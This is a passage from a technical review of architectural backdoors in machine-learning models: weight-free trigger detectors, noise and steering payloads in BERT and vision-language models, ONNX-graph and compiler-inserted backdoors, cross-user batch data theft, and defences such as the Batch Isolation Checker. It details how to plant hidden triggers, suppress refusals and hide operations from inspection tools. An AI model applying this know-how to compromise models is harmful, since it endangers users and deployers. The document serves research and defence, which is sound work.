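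Bober-Irizar and colleagues blame the limited set of designs that DARTS can search. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, had more success with an equally simple set of building blocks, but they used a different kind of trigger. Their attack, EVAS, uses a second neural network to compute a separate trigger for each image, so the architecture doesn't have to recognise one fixed pattern.

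The EVAS search looks for architectures against which such a trigger generator would be easy to train. It connects a generator to an untrained network with random weights and calculates

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how the network's output responds to changes in the generator's weights. A low ratio means that the generator should learn quickly. Among 900 random architectures, a lower ratio tended to go with a higher attack success rate. The search can therefore rank designs without training any of them. It repeatedly makes a small random change to one of the best candidates and discards the oldest.

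Pang and colleagues trained the chosen architecture on clean data, trained a generator against it, and then retrained the network from new random weights while keeping the generator fixed. They did the same with ResNet18 and two random architectures.

| Architecture | Attack success on CIFAR-10 before retraining | After retraining from scratch | Attack success on CIFAR-100 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
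| EVAS | 81.51% | 64.57% | 49.47% |
| ResNet18 | 59.73% | 31.15% | 44.39% |
| Random I | 53.21% | 39.72% | 35.80% |
| Random II | 47.04% | 45.02% | 39.24% |

The weakness survives retraining, but much of it is not specific to the chosen architecture. The generator's triggers also fooled ResNet18, which had no backdoor, 31.15% of the time on CIFAR-10 after retraining. These triggers work partly like adversarial examples, so the chosen architecture's own contribution is closer to the difference between its attack success rate and ResNet18's, which is 33.42 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 5.08 on CIFAR-100.

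Pang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations of filters create shortcuts for recognising the triggers. When they varied the filter sizes on five connections, the attack success rate ranged from 48.46% to 87.05% with no obvious pattern. They leave the cause for later work.

EVAS also requires more work from the attacker at test time, because the generator must process each image first, whereas anyone can add the same checkerboard to any image. The checkerboard detector still worked when the victim switched from objects to faces. The EVAS experiments don't show whether a fixed generator would, because the victim retrained on the same dataset the attacker had used to train the generator.

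## Architectural backdoors with a chosen trigger and a chosen output

The checkerboard backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues responds to one kind of pattern, and in its main version the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. Later designs let the attacker choose the trigger, and some the output too. Researchers have built them for image classifiers, language models, and models that process images and text together. All of them detect the trigger with fixed operations, but they differ in the payload (what the backdoor does after detecting the trigger), particularly in whether it still works after the learned weights change.

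### Detectors made of logic gates

Langford and colleagues build detectors for image classifiers out of logic gates. A logic gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. A NAND gate returns 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and a suitable combination of NAND gates can compute any yes-or-no function. The researchers make one from operations that ordinary networks already use:

$$\text{NAND}(a,b) = \text{sign}\big((1-a)+(1-b)\big)$$

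The sign function turns positive numbers into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the sum and the result are both 0. If either is 0, the sum is positive and the result is 1. To detect three white pixels followed by a black one, the attacker combines gates into "$a$ and $b$ and $c$ and not $d$", which gives 1 for the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the other 15 patterns. Larger triggers need more gates, but no gate contains a weight that training could change.

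This is only one way to make the gate. A random search over standard operations found 1,067 exact NAND gates that use four operations, and another 7,709 that are almost exact.

The attacker can also start with an imperfect detector and sharpen it. Let $d(x)$ be a score that equals $v$ whenever the trigger is present. The sharpened detector is

$$d^*(x) = \big(1-\text{ReLU}(d(x)-v)\big)^{\alpha}\,\big(1-\text{ReLU}(v-d(x))\big)^{\alpha}$$

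where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\alpha$ is a large power. If $v$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 50, a score of 1 gives 1, while a score of 0.9 gives 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.005. A near miss of 0.99 still gives about 0.6. The formula fails for scores far from $v$, since a score of 4 would give −2 to the 50th power, which is enormous. Langford and colleagues mention normalising a detector's output before raising it to a power, which would avoid this.

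### Changing the answer whatever the weights are

In one of their examples, the payload acts on the scores that the classifier gives to each class. Suppose the scores are 2, 5 and 1, and the attacker wants the first class to win. The added operations subtract the highest score from all three, which gives −3, 0 and −4 and doesn't change the model's answer. If the detector returns 1, they also raise the first score by one more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap is 4, so the first score rises by 5, from −3 to 2, and the first class wins. This works for any scores, because the first score ends up at 1 or more and the others stay at 0 or less.

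For their proof that a backdoor can survive any retraining, the researchers use a simpler payload:

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\big(1-d^*(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's normal list of scores. When $d^*(x)$ is 1, every score becomes zero regardless of the weights, so the model has no basis for choosing a class. Multiplying by zero also stops the error signal that training sends back through the network, so the victim couldn't train the backdoor away even with correctly labelled images that contained the trigger. The checkerboard backdoor isn't guaranteed to survive such training.

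The proof holds for any weights, but it assumes that the trigger reaches the detector intact. A victim who blurred or rescaled the input images might disable the backdoor without knowing it was there.

### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by three choices, which together give twelve types.

The attacker first decides how to detect the trigger. A constant-based detector compares the image with numbers stored in the computation graph, such as a copy of the trigger. An operator-based detector stores no numbers and computes the ones it needs, for example by subtracting the image from itself to get zero. Either kind can read the input image, as the checkerboard detector does, or the model's output, in which each position stands for a known class. One example reads only the output and responds to images with features that the first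 three classes share.

The detector's signal then has to reach the part of the network it will change. It can take a separate path that bypasses the network's normal calculations, as in the checkerboard backdoor, or a shared path through the normal layers as part of the data. An interleaved backdoor sends the signal through some layers and around others, and uses several small detectors that work together. This makes it harder to build and possibly much harder to find.

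Finally, the backdoor can be targeted, producing a particular wrong answer, or untargeted, harming the model's performance in any way. The table shows the overhead of each type in the researchers' implementations. The first figure in each pair is for operator-based detection and the second for constant-based detection.

| Path and goal | What the signal does | Increase in running time | Added lines of code |
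|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, targeted | Replaces the internal data with data that lead to the target class | 11,380% / 4.5% | over 100 / over 100 |
| Shared, untargeted | Destroys the input | 3.5% / 4.4% | 6 / 8 |
| Separate, targeted | Changes the output | 6.0% / 4.6% | 7 / 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | Corrupts the internal data | 5.4% / 4.3% | 6 / 9 |
| Interleaved, targeted | Combines several detectors | 7.7% / 6.2% | 20 / 16 |
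| Interleaved, untargeted | Combines several detectors | 8.0% / 6.4% | 22 / 15 |

Most types are short and barely slow the model down. The exception is the operator-based shared path with a target, which makes the model about 115 times slower. The signal it passes to the later layers has to resemble real data from the target class, and the detector must build that data without any stored numbers.

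### How well the twelve types survive training

The researchers trained classifiers with each of the twelve types on CIFAR-10 and report a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy for every type. They also trained models with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point. The finished weights were identical to the last bit, which shows that the detectors did not affect training.

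For untargeted backdoors, a success rate of 100% probably means that the trigger always took control, not that every answer was wrong. In a comparison on AlexNet, an untargeted backdoor left clean accuracy at 81.4%, the same as without an attack, and reduced accuracy on triggered images to 10.0%, which is what guessing would achieve.

All the experiments used a checkerboard trigger to make the results comparable with those of the earlier attack. The claim that other patterns would also work is therefore based on the logic of the gates, not on measured success rates.

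The types should also behave differently when the victim retrains the model for a new task. A backdoor that overrides the class scores will still favour the same output position, even if that position now stands for a different class. If the attacker chose position 3 when it stood for "cat", and the victim retrains the model on road signs, the trigger will produce whichever sign is now in position 3. A targeted backdoor on a shared path is less predictable. If it replaces the image with data that resemble a cat, a model trained only on road signs could give any answer. The researchers' proof covers the payload that sets all scores to zero, but not this case.

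A precise detector also lets an attacker add the backdoor after training, whereas the checkerboard backdoor had to be added before. Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into nine backdoored versions of the architecture. Eight matched or slightly exceeded the original's accuracy. The ninth fell to 90.76% because its detector gave an average response of 0.1 to clean images, and this signal interfered with the network's internal data. An attacker could therefore add a backdoor to a popular pretrained model without training anything.

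### Noise in a language model

Text makes detection easier. A language model first converts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words with fixed numbers, and a detector only has to check whether certain numbers occur. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, pair such a detector with a source of random noise. If $h$ is the output of one of the model's layers, the backdoor changes it to

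$$h' = h + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The detector sets $\sigma$ to about 1 for ordinary text and, in the main experiment, to 50 for text with the trigger. With a mean of zero, a feature of 0.8 might become 1.3 in the first case and −37 in the second. The paper describes this as changing the layer's weights, but the formula changes only its output.

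Miah and Bi tested the attack on text classification. They added the module after the last layer of BERT, a pretrained language model with about 109 million weights, and fine-tuned the result on five datasets. Their trigger words were "Mike", "Subsequently" and "are".

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy without the backdoor | Clean accuracy with it | Accuracy on triggered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
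| Emotion | 6 | 92.73% | 92.61% | 23.56% |
| AG News | 4 | 92.56% | 92.76% | 34.12% |
| Twitter Financial News | 20 | 87.35% | 86.20% | 9.34% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 93.42% | 93.97% | 54.38% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 90.68% | 90.86% | 60.85% |

DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave similar results. The attack is untargeted, so it does the most damage when there are many classes. With only two, a random guess is right half the time, which Miah and Bi acknowledge as a limitation. When they added a large constant bias to the noise, it pushed every prediction towards a single label, but not one they had chosen.

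They also report a "randomized attack success rate" of at least 98.5% on all five datasets, including IMDB, where the model still classified most triggered reviews correctly. To calculate it, they ran the model several times on each input and measured how much the answers varied, using the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave label $i$. Identical answers give 0, and an even split between two labels gives 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a success. But a model that answers correctly in 88% of runs and gives one wrong label in the other 12% has an entropy of about 0.53, so this too would count. Accuracy on triggered text is a better guide to the damage. The random answers could also expose the backdoor, since a user who submitted the same triggered sentence twice might get two different labels.

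A common trigger word such as "are" looks innocent, but if it were enough to activate the backdoor, ordinary sentences would do so constantly. Miah and Bi also tried requiring two or three trigger words at once. This slightly raised clean accuracy in some cases, which they attribute to fewer training examples triggering the noise.

The architectural backdoor wasn't always stronger than ordinary data poisoning. BadNL, which inserts trigger words into training texts, left accuracy on triggered inputs at 34.64% on Emotion, 25.72% on AG News and 51.30% on IMDB when it poisoned 1% of the training data. The architectural backdoor did more damage on Emotion but less on the other two. After Miah and Bi fine-tuned the models on a second dataset (AG News to Newspop, Emotion to Finance Emotion, and IMDB to SST-2), the architectural backdoor kept nearly all its effect, while BadNL lost most of its effect.

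Of two defences designed for text, BDDR failed and ONION helped. BDDR looks for words whose removal sharply changes the model's output probabilities, but the noise makes the output change whichever word is removed. ONION removes words that make a text less natural. It raised triggered accuracy to 81.77% on AG News and 85.02% on IMDB, close to normal, and to 44.65% on the Emotion dataset and 54.84% on the financial dataset. The paper calls the last two improvements slight, although the financial figure is several times the undefended level.

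Miah and Bi also trained a small language model from scratch with the module in its embedding layer, its attention layer, its output layer or all three. In every case, accuracy was much lower on triggered inputs than on clean ones. With the module in the output layer, accuracy on the Emotion dataset was 85.21% on clean inputs and 23.47% on triggered ones. This suggests that the backdoor survives training from random weights, but the measurements are rough. Nearly all the AG News accuracies are multiples of 1/13, such as 0.9230 for 12 out of 13, although the validation set contains 19,140 texts. The researchers may have calculated those accuracies on as few as 13 texts.

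### Steering a vision-language model

Noise can make a model fail, but it can't make the model say something in particular. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, replace the noise with a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour. They studied vision-language models, which connect images with text. At layer $i$, the backdoor changes the model's internal representation of the input, $\phi_i(x)$, to

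$$\tilde{\phi}_i(x) = \phi_i(x) + s\,T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is a trigger detector that returns 1 or 0, and $s$ is the stored direction. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model works as usual.

The detector compares the number of each input token, $z$, with the trigger's number, $\tau$:

$$T(x) = \max\,\sigma\big(100\,(0.5-|z-\tau|)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns large positive numbers into almost 1 and large negative numbers into almost 0. A matching token gives $\sigma(50)$. Token IDs are whole numbers, so any other token differs from the trigger by at least 1 and gives $\sigma(-50)$ or less. The maximum is therefore almost 1 if the trigger appears anywhere in the text.

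To find the direction, the attacker collects two sets of example inputs, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. The attacker runs both through the model, averages the internal representations of each set, and subtracts:

$$s = \lambda\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average for the examples with the behaviour, $\mu_B$ is the average for those without it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Averaging works because the examples cover different subjects, whose effects tend to cancel out. For instance, suppose each representation is two numbers. Two requests that the model refuses have representations (5, 3) and (3, −1), and two that it answers have (2, 2) and (0, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). The second number varies within each set but averages 1 in both, so it drops out. Adding (3, 0) to a harmless question at (1, 5) moves it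 to (4, 5), which the model treats as something to refuse.

The method comes from research by Arditi and colleagues on refusal in language models. It needs little data. For refusal, Briglia and colleagues used 32 requests in each set. They paired every request with the same black image, because directions calculated from text alone worked less well in a model that normally receives an image too. On one set of questions, this raised the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 64.8% to 98.7%.

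### Results on questions, pictures and searches

The researchers tested two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. With the refusal direction, the trigger made LLaVA refuse 98.7% and 99.8% of ordinary questions on two datasets and made Qwen refuse all of them. A second direction made the models call harmful images harmless nearly every time. A third promoted BMW. When shown 7,517 pictures of other makes, LLaVA identified the car as a BMW 99.8% of the time and Qwen 99.1%. The paper reports that clean accuracy on all three tasks was unchanged.

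The trigger was the word "image" for the first two tasks and "car" for the third. People often use such words when they ask about a picture, so a deployed model would refuse many ordinary questions and the user would soon notice. The success rates measure how strongly the direction acts, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer trigger.

For models that generate pictures, the group's trigger was the word "of" with its Latin "o" replaced by the Cyrillic letter, which looks the same to a person but has a different character code. The directions added nudity or violence to harmless requests. Another model, InstructBLIP, judged whether each picture contained the unwanted content. The table shows the share of pictures that did, for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

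| Model | Nudity without the trigger | Nudity with it | Violence without the trigger | Violence with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | about 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 52.4% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

The two newer models were more vulnerable. Briglia and colleagues suggest that their additional text-processing component may amplify the effect.

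The last task was image search with BLIP, a model that matches captions with photographs. On one set of queries, the top result showed a woman 15.2% of the time without the trigger and 65.1% with it. The correct photograph came first for 34.8% of queries without the trigger and 11.7% with it. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an attack that replaces men with women must often move the correct photograph out of first place. A direction towards men raised the share of top results showing a man from 30.8% to 75.9%.

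### Which payloads depend on the learned weights

All three groups use detectors that contain no learned weights. Their payloads differ more, and so does the evidence that they survive.

| Backdoor | Payload | Does the payload depend on learned weights? | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and colleagues | Overrides scores, or damages or replaces data inside the network | Not when it acts on the output scores; possibly when later layers must interpret the signal | Training from scratch for all twelve types, and insertion into a trained model |
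| Miah and Bi | Adds strong random noise | Hardly, as long as the noise is much larger than the features | Fine-tuning on new datasets, and training a small model from scratch |
| Briglia and colleagues | Adds a direction calculated from the released model | Yes | Neither fine-tuning nor retraining |

An attacker using noise needs to know only how large features usually are, not what they mean. Training could make the noise relatively weaker by making the features larger, but in Miah and Bi's tests they evidently didn't grow enough to protect the model.

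The meaning of a steering direction's numbers, by contrast, depends on the model's weights, and retraining from new random weights can move a feature to a different position. In the worked example, adding (3, 0) might then still disturb the model, but the attacker could no longer rely on it to cause a refusal. The strength must also suit the model. The strength that made LLaVA name BMW 99.8% of the time worked only 33.8% of the time on Qwen with Qwen's own direction, and doubling it reduced LLaVA's rate to zero because the text became incoherent.

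Briglia and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning leaves their detector unchanged, so the backdoor will still recognise its trigger. Fine-tuning could still stop the stored direction from producing the chosen behaviour, but the direction may well still work after light fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights only a little. Fine-tuning is the most important case in practice because few users can afford to retrain a large vision-language model from scratch. Researchers could test its effect by fine-tuning a backdoored model on a new task and counting how often the trigger still produced the attacker's output.

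## Backdoors in compiled models and in batches shared by several users

The architectural backdoors described so far are in a model's definition, where a careful reader could in principle find them. An attacker can also change the files that the computer runs, after the developer has finished the model.

### From source code to machine code

Developers usually define and train a model in a framework such as PyTorch. To deploy the model, they export its weights and computation graph to a file, often in the open format ONNX. A compiler then turns the graph into machine code, the instructions a particular processor carries out. The compiler's front end simplifies the graph, for example by merging operations, and its back end adapts each operation to the hardware.

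Reviewing one stage can't detect changes made at a later one. An operation added by the export tool doesn't appear in the source code, and one added by the compiler doesn't appear in the source code or the exported graph. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists 24 points between the raw data and the running model where an attacker could insert a backdoor.

Comparing two stages is hard because legitimate tools also change the graph. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a compiler replaces (0.1$x$ + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1 with 0.1$x$ + 0.2. The two graphs look different but compute the same thing, apart from rounding. Changes in behaviour are also an unreliable warning. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) cites a test of ONNX's own optimiser on more than 500 models, in which nearly 30% of the classifiers changed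 in accuracy.

### DeepPayload: adding a switch to a finished model

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, attack models inside phone apps. Their attacker has the app's model file but no training data, and never trains the victim's model. The researchers call these files compiled, but the TensorFlow and TFLite files they attacked still contain a graph that software can recover. The attacker adds a second path from the input to the output, with a trigger detector and a switch:

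$$y = m\,y_{\text{target}} + (1-m)\,f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $y_{\text{target}}$ is the output the attacker wants, and $m$ is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a photograph a probability of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and the attacker has stored 0.01 and 0.99 as $y_{\text{target}}$. The user gets the model's probabilities when $m$ is 0 and the attacker's when $m$ is 1.

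The detector is a small neural network that the attacker trains separately to recognize a real object anywhere in the picture. Li and colleagues trained one detector for each of three objects, using five photographs of the object pasted into ordinary pictures at various sizes and angles. They then asked 30 people to take photographs with and without the objects.

| Trigger | Triggered photographs detected | Share of detections that were correct | Overall accuracy |
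|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The abstract gives the backdoor's success rate as 93.5%, but this figure also counts cases where the detector correctly ignored a photograph without the icon. The attack success rate, as defined earlier, is closer to 89.3%, and it is much lower for the other two objects.

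Li and colleagues added the icon detector to five well-known image classifiers. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes detected the icon when it was absent. Each prediction took at most 1.3 milliseconds longer.

The researchers also tried the attack on 116 Android apps that contained models. In 54 of them, they could replace the model without crashing the app. These included payment apps and a traffic-sign reader. The test shows that the model files were easy to replace in these 54 apps, but the researchers demonstrated the trigger in only three of them. One of the three, an app that identifies banknotes for blind people, read a 20-euro note with a sticker on it as 500 Hungarian forints. An attacker would still have to get the altered app or model onto someone's phone.

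Inspecting the developer's training data, source code or original weights would not reveal this backdoor. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps. Li and colleagues expected this because such programs mostly look at code, and the attack changes only the model file. Of the 62 apps that resisted the attack, 34 had simple defences against repackaging, such as a check of the developer's signature. The others mostly used formats or inputs that the researchers' software did not support.

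### Changes to an exported graph

The same idea works on language models. Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer changed the exported ONNX graphs of Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B so that a secret phrase activated a stored direction that suppressed refusals, much like the steering attack on vision-language models. The attack success rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, and responses took about 1.2% longer. They did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

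They recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, since checking only the weights would miss the change. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. Comparing hashes can show that a file differs from the one its publisher released, but not that the published file was clean. Legitimate conversion to another format also changes the hash, so the user needs a trusted hash for each version.

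An added operation can also look ordinary. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes one that has the same type, attributes and data shapes as a genuine normalisation step elsewhere in the network. When NVIDIA's TensorRT optimised the graph, it merged parts of the normal path but kept the malicious branch.

### ImpNet: a malicious compiler

In Clifford and colleagues' attack, the developer's exported graph is clean and the compiler adds the backdoor. A victim could download a model that the attacker has already compiled, or use a compiler without checking its source code. The attacker could also contribute a malicious component to a trusted compiler, such as one that adds support for a new chip. The researchers demonstrated the attack by modifying TVM, a widely used compiler.

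The trigger is a pattern of repetition. Suppose the pattern is 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means a chosen value appears and 0 means it doesn't. The sequence 7, 4, 7, 7 matches, and so does 2, 9, 2, 2, so the attacker can choose a value that suits the input. In text, the value can be the word "and", with the trigger hidden in the spacing between its occurrences. In an image, the trigger is a 10-by-10 area in which some colour values differ from the rest by a single step, too little for a person to see.

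The image trigger is practically impossible for a defender to guess. Each of its 100 pixels has three colour values, and each value either matches or doesn't, which gives $2^{300}$ patterns. The 3-by-3 black-and-white patch discussed earlier has only 512. The text trigger is easier to guess because its seven gaps of one to nine words allow only $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, combinations. Clifford and colleagues consider that enough against a casual defender, and they found no match in all of Wikipedia.

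They report a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy on images and text. The backdoor works whatever the learned weights are, like Langford and colleagues' score-overriding backdoor. But the detector needs an exact match, so JPEG compression or a little random noise could destroy the image trigger. They suggest an attacker could design a sturdier one, but they did not build it.

Because the compiler adds the backdoor last, it is absent from the training data, the weights and the architecture that a defender would normally inspect. Retraining doesn't help if the developer uses the same compiler again. Clifford and colleagues also examined the machine code of an infected BERT model with Ghidra, a program that translates machine code into a more readable form. The attack had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. The names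 of the added functions hinted at their purpose, such as one containing "sliding_window", but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names. The researchers conclude that someone who knew the exact attack might find it, but that a general search is impractical.

They also suggest running every input twice, once with slight noise, and comparing the answers. This doubles the computation, and it would miss a trigger that still works when noise is added.

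### A clean model and an honest compiler

Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Compilers often change the order of operations to save time, which changes the rounding. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ordinary models, the differences were about one millionth or less and changed none of the sampled predictions.

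The attacker publishes a model whose weights exploit small numerical differences between the original and compiled versions. Suppose a neuron turns on only for values above 0.5000002. For an image with the trigger, the original model calculates 0.5000000, so the neuron stays off. The compiled model calculates 0.5000004, so the neuron turns on, and the attacker has trained the later layers to output the target class when this neuron is on. Ordinary images keep the neuron off in both versions.

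The group tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the attack success rate was 96.64% to 100%, which the abstract rounds up to 100%. The compiled and uncompiled models gave the same predictions on at least 99.9% of clean images.

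Testing only the original model is therefore not enough. Neural Cleanse would be hard to use on the compiled version, because its search needs gradients and compiled models usually lack the functions to calculate them. STRIP needs only the model's answers, so a defender could try it on the compiled version. The defender would also have to test on the users' hardware. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues aimed the attack at a single combination of compiler and processor. It succeeded 99.79% of the time on that combination and about 10.8% of the time on five others, which is close to chance.

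They also searched 100 popular public models and found "natural triggers" in 31. These are input features that make the compiled model's answer differ from the original's. The search started from inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost tied, where a tiny rounding difference can change the answer. These findings are a reason to test compiled models, but they aren't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in those 31.

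### How one user's request can reach another's

All these backdoors change the model's answer to the input that contains the trigger. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) show in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that an architectural backdoor can also affect other users. Servers often group requests from several users into a batch and run them through the model together to make better use of the hardware. Each request has its own row in the data, which the model should process separately from the others.

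Suppose the attacker's row is (1, 2), the victim's is (3, 4), and the model simply doubles each number. The attacker should receive (2, 4) and the victim (6, 8). A malicious graph contains an extra operation that copies one row over another when the attacker's request includes a trigger:

| Row | Normal output | "Get" attack | "Set" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (2, 4) | (6, 8) | (2, 4) |
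| Victim | (6, 8) | (6, 8) | (2, 4) |

With Get, the attacker receives the victim's answer and the victim notices nothing. With Set, the victim receives the attacker's answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so the backdoor can transfer a whole reply by repeating the copying at each step. A third attack, Steer, changes the victim's internal data to push the answer in a chosen direction. It can make the model repeat the victim's question, which Get alone would not reveal.

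The attacker must be able to change the model's architecture before deployment and later send a request to the server. Küchler and colleagues think the most likely attacker is a third party who converts a popular model to another format and republishes it. Their own attacks changed ONNX files. Get and Set together added 19 operations to the more than 4,000 in the Gemma-2B model, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

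The researchers did not measure success rates for Get and Set, which they say work every time by definition, but that holds only once the trigger has activated the backdoor. Their example code looks for the trigger in the first row of the batch and takes the victim's data from the second. If the server assigned rows at random in a batch of eight, the attacker's input would be in the first row only one time in eight. The attacker also can't choose who else is in the batch, so spying on a particular person would be difficult, though stealing data from whoever happens to be there is easier.

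They tested Steer on three models. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across seven choices of which layers to alter, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

| What the attacker wanted | Gemma-2B-IT | Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct | Apertus-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Refuse to help | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
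| Threaten to report the user | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

The results depend heavily on the choice of layer, but an attacker can test every layer in advance and use the best one. Any answer containing "sorry" counted as a refusal, which may explain why the unmodified Qwen model was counted as refusing 29% of the time. The rates measure how well steering controls an answer, not how often an attacker would share a batch with a victim.

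Retraining might disable these backdoors. Their detector adds up some of the model's internal numbers for the start of the prompt and compares the total with a stored value. New weights would probably change the trigger's total, so it would no longer match the stored value. Küchler and colleagues did not test this.

### Proving that the rows stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also built a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker. It follows every number through the computation graph and records which users' inputs could have influenced it. Storing a full list of users for each number would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest user number. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels as well:

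$$(a,b)\star(c,d) = \big(\min(a,c),\ \max(b,d)\big)$$

A value from user 1 has the label (1, 1), and one from user 2 has (2, 2). Adding the two values gives a result with the label (1, 2), which means the users' data have mixed. The model's weights have the neutral label (+∞, −∞), so multiplying user 1's value by a weight gives a result that still has the label (1, 1). A model passes only if every output has its own user's label. In the Get attack, the attacker's output could come from either user's row, depending on the trigger, so its label is (1, 2) and the model fails.

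Passing the check proves that no user's output depends on another user's input, whatever the trigger looks like. The proof covers the graph only at the input sizes checked, because a backdoor could stay inactive at one size and work at another. A server that accepts four batch sizes and ten prompt lengths would need 40 checks. The guarantee also assumes that the server and compiler are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover timing leaks.

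The group ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269 and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The method needs fixed data sizes, a model that uses batches and a rule for every operation in the graph, and not every file meets these conditions.

The researchers traced the 269 leaks to dynamic quantization, not to planted backdoors. Dynamic quantization is a common way to save computation by rounding numbers to 256 levels. It spaces these levels between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can slightly change another's. For example, if all the values in a batch run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.60 stays at 0.60. If another user's values in the batch go up to 10, the levels are ten times as far apart and 0.60 becomes about 0.59. Küchler and colleagues say this may be difficult to exploit.

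They give no false-alarm rate. The checker can raise false alarms because it tracks every value that could influence a number, even if that value has no effect on the result. If a graph added user 2's value to user 1's and then subtracted it again, the result would depend only on user 1, but its label would still be (1, 2). An operator would have to investigate each failed check or reject some harmless models.

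Each check took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, so the 40 checks in the example would take at most 20 hours. Processing each request alone would also isolate users from each other, but it would be less efficient than batching.

The checker doesn't test for backdoors that stay within one row. A model altered with DeepPayload could pass, because its switch changes only the output for the image that contains the trigger. A model with a backdoor in its weights could also pass. A malicious compiler that processed the graph after the check could add the row-copying operation, and the proof would no longer apply to the program the server runs.

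## Whether architectural backdoors can be found

Architectural backdoors that the Batch Isolation Checker doesn't cover are harder to find, because most standard defences examine weights or training data, and these backdoors can leave both untouched.

### Why defences that work on weights miss them

Fine-Pruning can't remove a detector made of fixed operations, because the detector has no weights to delete or retrain. A defender can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model on triggered inputs with correct labels. Childress and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the trigger, and that training has little to correct if the backdoor rarely activates.

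Neural Cleanse's search relies on gradual changes in the model's output, but the sign function in Langford and colleagues' logic gates is flat everywhere except at zero. If an image matches three of the four pixels in a trigger, the backdoor's trigger detector gives the same output as if it matched none, so a partial match doesn't guide the search toward the full trigger.

Common tools for inspecting models can also miss the added operations. The PyTorch framework's list of a model's components leaves out logic gates written directly into the calculation. The drawing tool torchviz shows only components that have learned weights. Briglia and colleagues store their steering direction in a "buffer", which PyTorch saves with the model but doesn't include among the trainable weights. A defender therefore has to read the code or inspect the full computation graph.

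### Reading the code

Langford and colleagues tested whether people can find these backdoors by reading code. They recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In the first part, participants saw the code for two image classifiers, had one minute to review each, and chose the one they preferred. In the second, the researchers told them the models might contain architectural backdoors and gave them two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious.

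The table shows the results for the six backdoored models.

| Backdoored model | Clean model shown with it | Chose the backdoored model | Found the backdoor after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet | 3 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| ConvNeXt | RegNet | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
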